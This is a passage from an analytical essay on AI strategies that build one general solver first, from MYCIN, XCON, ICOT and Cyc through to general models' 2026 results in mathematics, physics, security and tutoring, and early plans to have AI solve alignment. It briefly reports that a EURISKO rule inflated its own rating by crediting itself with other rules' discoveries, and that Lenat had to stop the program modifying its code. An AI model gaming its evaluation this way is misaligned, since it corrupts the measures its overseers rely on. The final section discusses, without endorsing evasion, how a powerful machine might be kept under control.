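Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as running in a research setting, with clinical use to follow further evaluation. The 1979 evaluation provided some of this, but left open whether doctors would accept the program, what it would cost, and who would be legally responsible for its advice. Every patient in the test had infectious meningitis, so the evaluation also did not show what would happen if a doctor consulted MYCIN about someone with a different illness.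 MYCIN ran on a large shared computer, had no connection to hospital records, and could take half an hour of typing per patient. A better inference engine would have done little to reduce any of this residual work.

### XCON and the cost of keeping up

Expert systems did better in business, where a company could decide to use one. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and an order might leave out a cable or include more discs than the cabinets could hold. Maxa Press noted in a report on expert systems that DEC had already tried and failed to automate the checking with conventional programs. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote a rule-based program, first called R1 and later XCON, which DEC began using in 1980.

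XCON worked forwards from the order, adding and placing parts until the design was complete. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, and was saving DEC about $25 million a year (another estimate is $40 million). Its designs could be checked, because technicians found the mistakes when they assembled the machine.

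XCON's rules kept changing because DEC kept releasing new parts. The system grew from fewer than 1,000 rules to 6,200 over seven years, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) put the share that changed each year at about half, which at 6,200 rules is about 3,100 a year.

Each change also became harder to make. One XCON rule, translated in course notes from the University of Auckland, helps decide whether a disc can go into a particular cabinet. Its first condition checks that the program has reached the step of mounting parts in containers, so anyone who edits the rule has to understand the order in which XCON works as well as the hardware. The number of pairs of rules that might interfere also grows much faster than the number of rules. A program with 800 rules has about 320,000 pairs, and one with 6,200 has about 19 million. Most pairs never interact, but it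 takes work to find out which ones do. DEC eventually designed a new rule language and began rewriting XCON in it.

XCON was still a success by any ordinary business standard. But DEC achieved this by working directly on one problem, and had to keep working on that problem for as long as its products changed.

### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Builders of expert systems soon found that the engine was easier to build than the knowledge was to supply. The main difficulty, which Feigenbaum called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, was the slow work of putting what experts know into a form a program can use. Experts are often good at deciding cases but poor at explaining how they do it. So a specialist called a knowledge engineer would interview the expert, write some rules, run them on past cases and show the expert the mistakes. The expert would then remember an exception, and the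 engineer would write another rule.

Lenat estimated that a useful commercial system took about ten person-years. At that rate, a company that wanted systems for 20 fields would need about 200 person-years of work on rules, but could copy the engine 20 times with almost no extra work. With the general solver built, most of the effort had shifted to the work that remained in each field.

Some researchers tried to have programs find the rules. Meta-DENDRAL, a companion to the Stanford chemistry program, found new rules about how one small family of steroids breaks apart. But chemists first had to give it measurements along with the correct structures, and most fields had no such collection of solved cases.

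Expert systems also had no way to recognise a problem they were not built for. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik observed in *Expert Systems* (1986) that programs such as MYCIN concentrate on a single task, and that their rules often do not specify the limits of what they cover. Lenat liked to give the example of a medical program that diagnosed a rusty car with measles because the user truthfully answered that it had reddish spots. Researchers called this brittleness. More medical rules would not help much, because the program lacked the knowledge that cars don't get measles.

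Commercial enthusiasm for expert systems faded in the late 1980s, and the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987. Rule-based programs survived as ordinary software, such as the systems that warn hospital staff when two drugs should not be given together.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had meanwhile made the inference engine a national project. Earlier generations of computers had used valves, then transistors, then integrated circuits with more and more parts. The fifth generation was meant to draw inferences from stored knowledge. The ministry presented the plan at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. In April 1982 it opened a research institute, ICOT, under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi.

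The 1981 planning report clearly states a master-problem strategy, in which the programme would start with the hardware and software for fast inference because all its other goals depended on them. The report predicted that the new machines would raise productivity in parts of the economy where it was low, save energy and help Japan cope with an ageing population. More specific goals included machine translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy. Other governments took the plan seriously, partly because Japanese firms had done well in cars and memory chips. Britain began the Alvey programme in 1983, helping to revive AI research there after the Lighthill report, and the United States expanded military funding for AI.

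ICOT chose logic programming, in which a program is a set of facts and rules, and the computer runs it by drawing inferences from them. One rule might be that someone is a grandparent if they are the parent of a parent. To find Ann's grandchildren, the computer looks for Ann's children and then for their children. It can search for each child's children separately, so it seemed natural to divide the work among many processors. The target was at least 100 million inferences a second, roughly a thousand times what good machines could do in 1981.

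The gain from extra processors depends on how much of a task they can share. If 5 per cent of the work has to happen in sequence, 512 processors finish only about 19 times as fast as one. ICOT also had to give up automatic search to make parallel programs manageable. Prolog, the best-known logic language, automatically goes back and tries another rule when one leads nowhere. ICOT's language, KL1, commits to the first rule whose conditions hold. That made it better for controlling many processors, but programmers had to write much of the search themselves.

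By 1992 ICOT had built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, along with an operating system and trial programs for tasks such as legal reasoning and circuit design. Inference speed was in the range the planners had asked for. One program, a theorem prover, settled some open questions in algebra about whether certain multiplication tables exist. But ICOT had dropped most of the work on speech and pictures early on, and nothing it built came close to the translation goal. The project also had no measurable effect on energy use or the care of older people.

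The government had spent more than $400 million. In June 1992 it offered ICOT's software free to anyone, but few people took it. Ordinary workstations had become so fast and cheap that companies had little reason to buy a special machine and learn a new programming language. A longer project might have produced better machines, but most users did not need faster inference. Japanese companies had built many useful expert systems during the same decade, nearly all of which ran on standard computers.

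An American panel led by Feigenbaum visited Japan in 1992. *The Fifth Generation*, his 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck, had warned Americans about the project. The panel credited ICOT with real advances in parallel computing but found little effect on commercial expert systems. It also concluded that the project had drawn talented young people into AI and computer design. Most of ICOT's researchers were on loan from companies such as Fujitsu and Hitachi, and went back after a few years with new skills. Those skills were probably the project's most useful result for Japanese industry, though a training programme could have taught them more cheaply.

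Fuchi replied to critics that ICOT's task had always been to develop basic technology, and that outsiders had exaggerated it. He was partly right, since journalists had written about computers that would think, and ICOT never had the staff to build everything in the planning report. But the report was official, and its larger aims had helped to win the project's funding.

### Cyc: a knowledge base for everything

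American computer companies responded to Japan by founding a joint research organisation, MCC, in Austin, Texas. In 1984 Lenat left Stanford to start Cyc at MCC. Cyc took a different approach to the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. People would enter common sense by hand once, and every later program could use it.

Lenat came to Cyc through two programs meant to make discoveries. AM, his doctoral project of 1976, started with 115 ideas from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. One rule was to look for a looser version of a concept if examples of it were very rare. AM arrived at the prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Then it ran out of worthwhile things to do. Lenat could restart it by adding rules, but it always stalled again before long.

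Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also devise new rules of thumb. In 1981 it helped him win a national tournament of a space-battle game. Most players entered about 20 large ships, while his fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small weapons. But Lenat checked the program's work every morning and removed bad rules, and he credited himself with 60 per cent of the victory. One of EURISKO's own rules contributed nothing but rose almost to the maximum rating by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Lenat had to prevent the program from modifying part of its code. EURISKO, too, eventually stopped producing anything new.

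Lenat thought that people don't run out of ideas in this way because they can draw on everything else they know. A doctor who is stuck, for example, might think of an infection as an invading army and try to contain it. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that machine learning and language understanding had also failed to scale up because programs lacked this broad knowledge, and that "the more we know, the more we can learn". If so, it made sense to leave both until a large knowledge base was ready. Cyc is the purest case of a master-problem strategy in the record because its founders named the downstream problems, gave a reason for putting them off, and published a timetable.

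*From Cyc to Intelligent Assistant* later described the plan as three phases of about ten years each. First, people would enter knowledge by hand, which Lenat compared to priming a pump. Then Cyc would learn by reading and conversation, and finally it would make its own discoveries.

### Entering common sense

The team began with encyclopedia articles. The first was about coke, a fuel made by heating coal without air. The article's facts, including coke's colour, hardness and use in smelting, took a few lines to encode. But a reader also has to know that half a piece of coke is still coke and that fuel is usually gone once burned. Lenat and colleagues found that understanding the article required some economics too, because a reader has to know that people smelt ore only when the metal is worth more than the coal and ore.

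Understanding a story requires more background knowledge. The Cyc team considered the sentences "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Connecting them requires knowing that Wellington was still alive, that people react only to events they have heard about, and that news of a famous man's death travels. The team then asked why people pass on news at all, and ended up drafting a list of basic human motives.

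The project soon gave up on encoding encyclopedia articles themselves and concentrated on what their writers took for granted, such as that you have to be awake to eat (Lenat 1995). According to the abstract of that article, *CYC*, the project had by 1995 used a person-century of work and entered about a million such statements by hand, covering some 100,000 concepts.

Each statement in Cyc is a logical formula, called an assertion, that can hold in one context but not another. For example, Socrates is alive in the context of 430 BC but not 1995. Most assertions are defaults, so Cyc can infer that Pingu the bird can fly, then withdraw that conclusion when told that Pingu is a penguin.

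Searching a million assertions with one general inference engine was far too slow, so Cyc's staff eventually wrote more than 1,100 engines specialised for particular kinds of question. In 2010 they turned off the most general engine because Cyc ran faster without it.

### The dates and what happened

Liu, in *Cyc*, a long archival essay that appeared online in 2025, traces the project's forecasts through its papers and Lenat's interviews.

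| Forecast made | What Lenat expected | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles in Cyc by 1993 | The team had dropped this goal for background knowledge |
| 1990 | Enough knowledge by 1995 for reading to take over from hand entry | About a million assertions in 1995, and people were still entering them |
| 1995 | Learning by reading and discovery within ten years | In a 2006 test, Cyc's translations of English sentences into logic were right about half the time |
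| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and everything humanity knows by 2011 | About 15 million in 2015 |

In 2016 Lenat called Cyc essentially done and turned to selling it. By the time he died in 2023, Cyc held about 30 million assertions and had taken some 2,000 person-years and $200 million, according to Liu, who found no evidence that it had become generally intelligent.

A rough calculation shows how far Cyc was from learning mostly by reading. At 2,000 hours per person-year, a million assertions in 100 person-years works out to 12 minutes each, and 30 million in 2,000 person-years works out to eight. These figures count all the staff's work, including programming and customer projects, so entering each fact took less time. Still, if Cyc had begun to learn mostly by reading, the time per assertion should have fallen towards zero. Liu estimates that the cost of each new assertion dropped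 sevenfold in later years, but suspects that much of this came from entering business rules that customers had already written down.

Reading never took over. Turning English into logic depends on the sort of knowledge Cyc was collecting. For example, a reader has to know the sizes of things to tell which kind of pen is meant in "the ink is in the pen" and "the sheep is in the pen". Lenat bet that this would become easy once Cyc had enough knowledge. The threshold may have been much higher than he thought. Liu suspects instead that much of what sentences mean does not fit into logical formulas at all. We can't tell from the project's own record which is right, because progress would have looked slow either way. But programs that learned from raw text later acquired a great deal of common-sense knowledge without a hand-built base, so Lenat was wrong that learning had to wait for one.

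The early milestones may have made this harder to notice. Lenat and colleagues had set out ways to measure progress, which was more than most AI projects did. But apart from the use of analogies, the measures mainly covered how much knowledge people had entered and how quickly they could enter it, so Cyc could meet them for years without getting better at reading.

### The defenders' reply

Cyc's supporters could point to a lasting business. Lenat moved the project into a company, Cycorp, in 1995, and he reported that it had always been profitable and had no debt. Its customers included American defence and intelligence agencies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could ask for patients who had an infection after a particular heart operation. Cyc would find candidates and give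 its chain of reasoning for each one, which most learning systems of that time could not do. But the doctors had to build each query by choosing among interpretations that Cyc offered.

The strongest figure in Cyc's favour also comes from the Cleveland project. Lenat said that the project required 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5 per cent of the knowledge base, and that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer queries were already there. This suggests the reuse he had promised, but it doesn't show how much those assertions helped. A fact such as that patients are people could be used in every answer and add little, and an ordinary database would not have to represent it. Cycorp never published a comparison with the same service built without Cyc, which would have been a fair test. Some former employees, writing anonymously online, suspected that customers would have done about as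 well with software written for their own problem.

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour building knowledge into AI systems, pointed out in 2015 that Cycorp had published no systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. Without one, it is unfair to call Cyc useless, but there is also little evidence that it worked. Lenat told a meeting of expert-system pioneers in 2018 that Cycorp was "the last surviving large expert system company".

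The idea behind Cyc can be defended even if Lenat was wrong about how AI systems would acquire their knowledge. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agreed wholeheartedly that anything worth calling AI needs a lot of knowledge of the world built in. He thought the open question was how to encode and use that knowledge.

In his last paper, written with Marcus in 2023, Lenat acknowledged that people still checked every new assertion by hand before it went into Cyc, and that chatbots such as ChatGPT were often better than Cyc at understanding English. He and Marcus suggested combining Cyc with language models, which would translate text into logic for Cyc to reason with. Under the 1984 plan, the knowledge base was supposed to make reading possible, but this proposal relied on models that had learned to read without it.

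## General learning systems, 2010–2026: which deferred problems were solved

While Cyc's staff were still typing in facts, DeepMind's founders set out to build machines that learn for themselves. Hassabis's slogan about solving intelligence first is a master-problem strategy, though it sets no date. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he described the company as a kind of Apollo programme for AI that would rely on "general-purpose learning machines", according to IBTimes UK.

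Like Apollo, DeepMind had clear tests of success, because it chose to start with games. Its program AlphaGo learned partly from human games and beat a world champion at Go in 2016. In 2017, a successor called AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and learned by playing against itself. It overtook the best existing programs in all three. Unlike Deep Blue, AlphaZero learned its own evaluation function. Google DeepMind describes this line of programs as "increasingly general", and has used them to compress videos and find faster computer algorithms.

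In a conversation published by McDowell, Hassabis said in June 2026 that the "broad arcs" of the plan had gone "unbelievably well". This fairly describes the first step. The results of the second step are much more uneven, and some of the best came by a different route from the one in the slogan.

### Sutton's argument for general methods

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

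1. The cost of computing falls exponentially over decades.
2. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing can improve a program soonest by building in what experts know.
3. Those gains level off, and the built-in knowledge often makes it harder to use more computing later.
4. Search and learning keep improving as computing grows, so they end up ahead.

If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows only fourfold during a three-year project, and building in expert knowledge may well help more than that. Over 15 years, computing power grows about a thousandfold. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers had resisted a cruder method that relied on more computing power until it beat theirs. Nielsen, a sympathetic outsider, noted that it is still tempting to build in expertise.

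The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that general methods contain a lot of human ingenuity too. For example, the networks that had transformed computer vision were built on the assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture, and they learned from images that people had labelled. Brooks was right, but one person can write down a general assumption about pictures once, which is much less work than writing a thousand rules about cats.

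Sutton's argument is about how to build AI, and it only partly supports leaving a problem alone. He claims that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, but they may come too late for anyone with a deadline. DEC's rules for configuring computers saved it millions of dollars a year in the 1980s, when no learning system could have done the job. In Sutton's examples, a program can also easily check whether it succeeded, though the essay doesn't rely on this. A chess game ends in a result, and a speech recogniser's output can be compared with a transcript.

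### Machine translation, from ALPAC to learned systems

Translation is the clearest case where waiting would have been worthwhile. In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating about 60 Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years.

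American agencies spent about $20 million over the next decade. In 1964 they asked a committee under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, known as ALPAC, to review the results. It reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful system. It also found no shortage of human translators. It recommended basic research on language and better aids for translators, and American funding for machine translation then largely ended.

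Some people kept writing translation rules. From 1977 a Canadian program, Météo, translated weather bulletins into French, which was feasible because bulletins use few words and repeat the same phrases. The European Commission adopted a broader system, Systran, whose output usually needed heavy editing. The main difficulty was choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word, a problem Cyc later met too.

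In the late 1980s a group at IBM stopped writing rules for translation and had a program learn it from the records of Canada's parliament, which exist in English and French. Suppose such a program has only two pairs of phrases, *la maison* with *the house* and *la fleur* with *the flower*.

1. At first *la* is equally likely to mean *the*, *house* or *flower*.
2. The program counts which words appear together. *La* appears with *the* twice but with *house* and *flower* only once each, so the chance that it means *the* rises from 1/3 to 1/2.
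3. *La* now explains *the* better than it explains *house*, so *maison* gets more of the credit for *house*. The chance that *maison* means *house* rises from 1/2 to 4/7.
4. After another round the two chances are 0.69 and 0.64, and further rounds push both towards 1.

Without being told any French, a program that does the same kind of counting on millions of sentences becomes a usable if clumsy translator. Google released one in 2006 and in 2016 replaced it with a neural network, which made about 60 per cent fewer errors on several language pairs in Google's own tests. Translation is now one of many abilities of general AI models.

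As of December 2026, machines have solved translation for everyday text in widely written languages, roughly 60 years later than Dostert forecast. Someone who gave up writing translation rules in 1966 and came back in 2016 would have missed very little, because the new systems used hardly any of those rules. Waiting also did little harm, since human translators were available throughout. ALPAC was therefore right to advise against more direct work, although the basic linguistics research it recommended did not produce the eventual solution.

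The case is weaker as an argument for everyone to defer a problem. The IBM program could learn only because professional translators had already translated decades of debates. Work on translation also helped produce the general solver. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the type of network that today's general models use. If everyone had left translation alone until general AI arrived, general AI might have arrived later.

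### AlphaFold, a specialist built with general techniques

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Measuring that shape in the laboratory can take months or years, but reading the order of the amino acids is quick. So biologists had wanted since the 1970s to predict the shape from the order. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences describes this as a "fifty-year grand challenge" that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved in 2020.

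AlphaFold 2 competed in a contest, held every two years, in which research teams predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. It was a good test because laboratories had measured the shapes but not yet released them. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of the laboratory measurements. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

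AlphaFold learned from data, as Sutton would have advised, but DeepMind built it only to predict protein shapes and used knowledge of biology and geometry in its design. It compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because two positions that tend to mutate together probably touch. Part of the network works on triples of positions, since if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. AlphaFold trained on roughly 170,000 shapes that experimenters had measured over half a century.

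DeepMind solved protein structure prediction, a problem from step two of its plan, before it had finished step one. By this report's scoring rules, that counts in favor of not waiting. A laboratory that had put off work on protein structures until a general AI could solve them would have lost several years. A predicted structure also does not show how the protein moves, what binds to it or whether a drug that binds to it is safe.

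### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

By autumn 2026 general models were solving well-known problems that nobody had designed them to solve. One was a question about a puzzle called 3-SAT. An example of the puzzle is a host who has a list of conditions for a party, each with three alternatives, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol", and wants to know whether any guest list meets them all. Checking a proposed list takes a moment, but n possible guests give 2ⁿ lists to try, which is about a billion for 30 guests and 10³⁰ for 100.

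Programs can do better than trying every list. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit on how much better, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases with n guests, for some fixed c above zero. If c were 0.1, every ten extra guests would double this minimum. Many proofs that other problems are hard started from this assumption.

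The exponential time hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm for which the number of extra variables needed to double the running time keeps growing as the problem gets larger. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (pieces of words), and people then helped with the presentation. OpenAI announced a similar result from its own model on 26 October. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that hardness proofs relying on the hypothesis have lost their support, though their conclusions may still be true.

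The result answers a theoretical question completely but has no direct practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result is also weak evidence for deferral, because complexity theorists had worked on the hypothesis for 27 years rather than leaving it for AI.

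### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. One formula estimates how many prime numbers lie below a given number x. For one million, it gives about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of x.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of computer code, without a paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Torres also cites reporting by Quanta Magazine that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, and that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Number theorists produced that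 work by studying mathematics directly, and if they had all stopped in the 1970s to wait for a machine, it would have had much less to build on.

### How machine-checked proof replaces trust

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this by confirming that a fixed rule allows each step, regardless of why the step is there or who thought of it.

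A person reading one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to read 17 million lines. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that two programs checked the exported proof, a 61.6-gigabyte file, one in 27 minutes 42 seconds and the other in 3 minutes 15 seconds.

But the kernel checks only that the proof matches the theorem as written in the code. Eight days before the announcement, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, listed four questions to ask about AI-written proofs.

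1. **Does the code state the right theorem?** Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a careless version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.
2. **Does the code compile?** Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory on an earlier Anthropic proof of 13 million lines.
3. **Does it prove the theorem it appears to state?** Someone could change a definition deep inside the code.
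4. **Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through?** Lean has had at least one such bug.

A day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the proof passed on all four counts. Dozens of people had compiled it. Several independent checkers accepted it, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. The checks ran on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered.

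So nobody has to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic. Trust is a separate condition for deferral only because people often cannot check the solver's answers well enough, and here they could. People still have to check that the statement proved in Lean is the intended theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already written and vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. For the classification of finite simple groups, which another AI system has proved in Lean, a careful reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not contain a statement of the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not claimed that it did).

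Some mathematicians objected to the whole procedure. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics complained that no human being could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that nobody could be fully certain it was correct. The certification a few hours later addressed the worry about correctness about as well as possible. The objection about understanding still stands, because mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, partly so that they can prove others, and they have hardly begun that work for this proof.

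### Physics calculations, and what comes before them

Physicists have no equivalent of Lean, but many of their calculations end in a number. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One was to redo, for four dimensions, a published calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime. This had taken an author of the original paper about a day, and two of the weaker AI systems failed because they used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

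OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of about $2.30. Without web search, it solved 46. The one problem no system solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve.

Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When the specialists looked again, they found mistakes in their own solutions, and the model's answers were correct. Without that second look, the reported score would have been lower. The result is impressive, but it also means that comparing an answer with an expert's is a less reliable check than a formal proof.

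The same researchers asked why AI agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They answered that a physicist must first form a theory, choose a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation. In their experience, agents asked to suggest problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and rarely switch to an easier question when the first one proves too hard. They had not measured this, and other physicists may have seen better results. But the benchmark gives no reason to doubt their account, since specialists had done all the earlier steps before the models began.

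### When an answer is only the start

In software security, a lot of work can remain after AI correctly identifies a flaw. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which its partners and its own staff use AI to look for security flaws in important programs. By October the company had over 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source software and had reviewed about 6,000 of them by hand. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

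On 2 November, Anthropic's public list held 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that the list marked 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, the people who look after each program. EconoTimes gives 5,087 as disclosed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted nearly 12,000 findings added since September and 15 fixes. Maintainers of the widely used program curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

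VulnCheck sells security services, and its summary is harsher than it had to be, given the figures. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, pointed out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. So 217 is too low as a total for the project, but it is a fair indication of what happens when one person finds a flaw and another has to fix it. A maintainer, often a volunteer, has to understand the flaw, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, release it and persuade users to install it.

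Medicine has a longer delay of the same kind. Insilico Medicine, which uses specialised AI to design drugs, announced that it had given the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, on 9 September 2026. The company says it took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug, finishing in early 2021. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Even if AI had designed the drug in one afternoon, patients would still be waiting until about 2028. Faster design helps more when a company tests many candidates, but each one has to go through trials, and most experimental drugs fail.

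Three randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 gave conflicting results.

| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Eight weeks of sessions led by teachers | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | 18 middle schools in Tennessee, using Khan Academy | Small gains, much the same with or without the AI tutor |
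| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | Courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

A rise of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average student to about the 60th percentile, and a fall of 0.37 would move one to about the 36th. The models can explain school mathematics well, so the differences probably come from how people used them. In Sierra Leone teachers ran the sessions, although the stronger students gained most. In Tennessee students seldom opened the tutor. At the university some students may have let the model do work they needed to do themselves, though lower grades alone don't show that. The trials differ in too many other ways to confirm that usage explains the results, and Google DeepMind was testing its own product. A more capable model would not obviously change any of these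 results.

### Does checkability explain the split?

So far, general models seem to solve a problem when people can easily check the answer. This makes sense because developers can train a model on millions of attempts if a program scores each one, and users who can check an answer don't have to trust its source.

| Problem | Checking an answer | What a good answer leaves to do |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Minutes of computing, once experts have vetted the statement | Understanding the proof |
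| Physics calculations | Comparison with an expert's result | Choosing the question, which comes first |
| Software flaws | A skilled person's time for each report | Repair, release and installation |
| A new drug | Years of trials | Manufacture and prescription |
| Tutoring | Months of teaching, with a comparison group | Getting students to use it well |

The idea explains most of the table, but some problems remain unsolved even though their answers are easy to check. In Subset Sum, the task is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Anyone can check an answer by adding, yet Fortnow notes that the best algorithms still take about 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers, and the new result on 3-SAT doesn't help.

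Translation is an exception in the other direction, because models learned to translate without an exact test of a good translation. Even two skilled translators rarely produce the same page, but models had many human translations to imitate. A large stock of good human work can therefore replace a scorer, at least up to the standard of that work. This helps explain why general models also write competent letters and policies.

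Software flaws are the most awkward case, because fixes lag far behind discoveries even though a flaw is often easier to confirm than a theorem is to understand. A tester can run the attack and see whether the program crashes. A verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis would settle whether it is true, whereas a list of confirmed flaws doesn't make software secure until someone fixes them. Checkability explains which answers arrive and win acceptance quickly, but when the problem is solved depends on how much work remains.

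### Forecasts that were too low

People who wait for a solver also need to know when it will come. The forecasts of 1957 were decades too early, and Lenat's forecasts for Cyc were no better. Recent forecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

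Todd's forecast was among the bolder ones. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, would be 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they were earning $100 billion a year by July.

This weakens a common objection to master-problem strategies, that the solver always comes late. But test scores and company revenue measure the solver's ability and sales, not how long a particular problem will take to solve. For example, correctly predicting the mathematics of 2026 wouldn't have helped a patient with scarred lungs estimate when the drug in trial might be available. Eighteen months is also a short period, in which a single burst of progress can make every cautious forecaster wrong at once.

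## Plans to have AI solve alignment, 1965–2026

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good meant a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. As of December 2026, nobody has. Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI.

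I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo notes that people who quote the passage usually leave this condition out. The condition already defers part of the control problem to the machine. Its builders would have to make it docile, and it would then tell them how to control it.

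Good's plan is also circular. The machine would have to be docile before anyone could rely on its advice about how to control it, so people would need some reason other than that advice to trust it.

Six years earlier, Good had left more of the problem to people. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected machines that design better machines to take over all the problems of science and technology, leading to either utopia or human extinction. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

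### Leaving the choice of values to the machine

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the question of what would serve human beings. A machine powerful enough to shape the future would do so according to the values its builders gave it, and the builders may not know what they truly want or what is in their interest. Bostrom proposed indirect normativity, which means giving the machine a method for working out the right values rather than a list of them.

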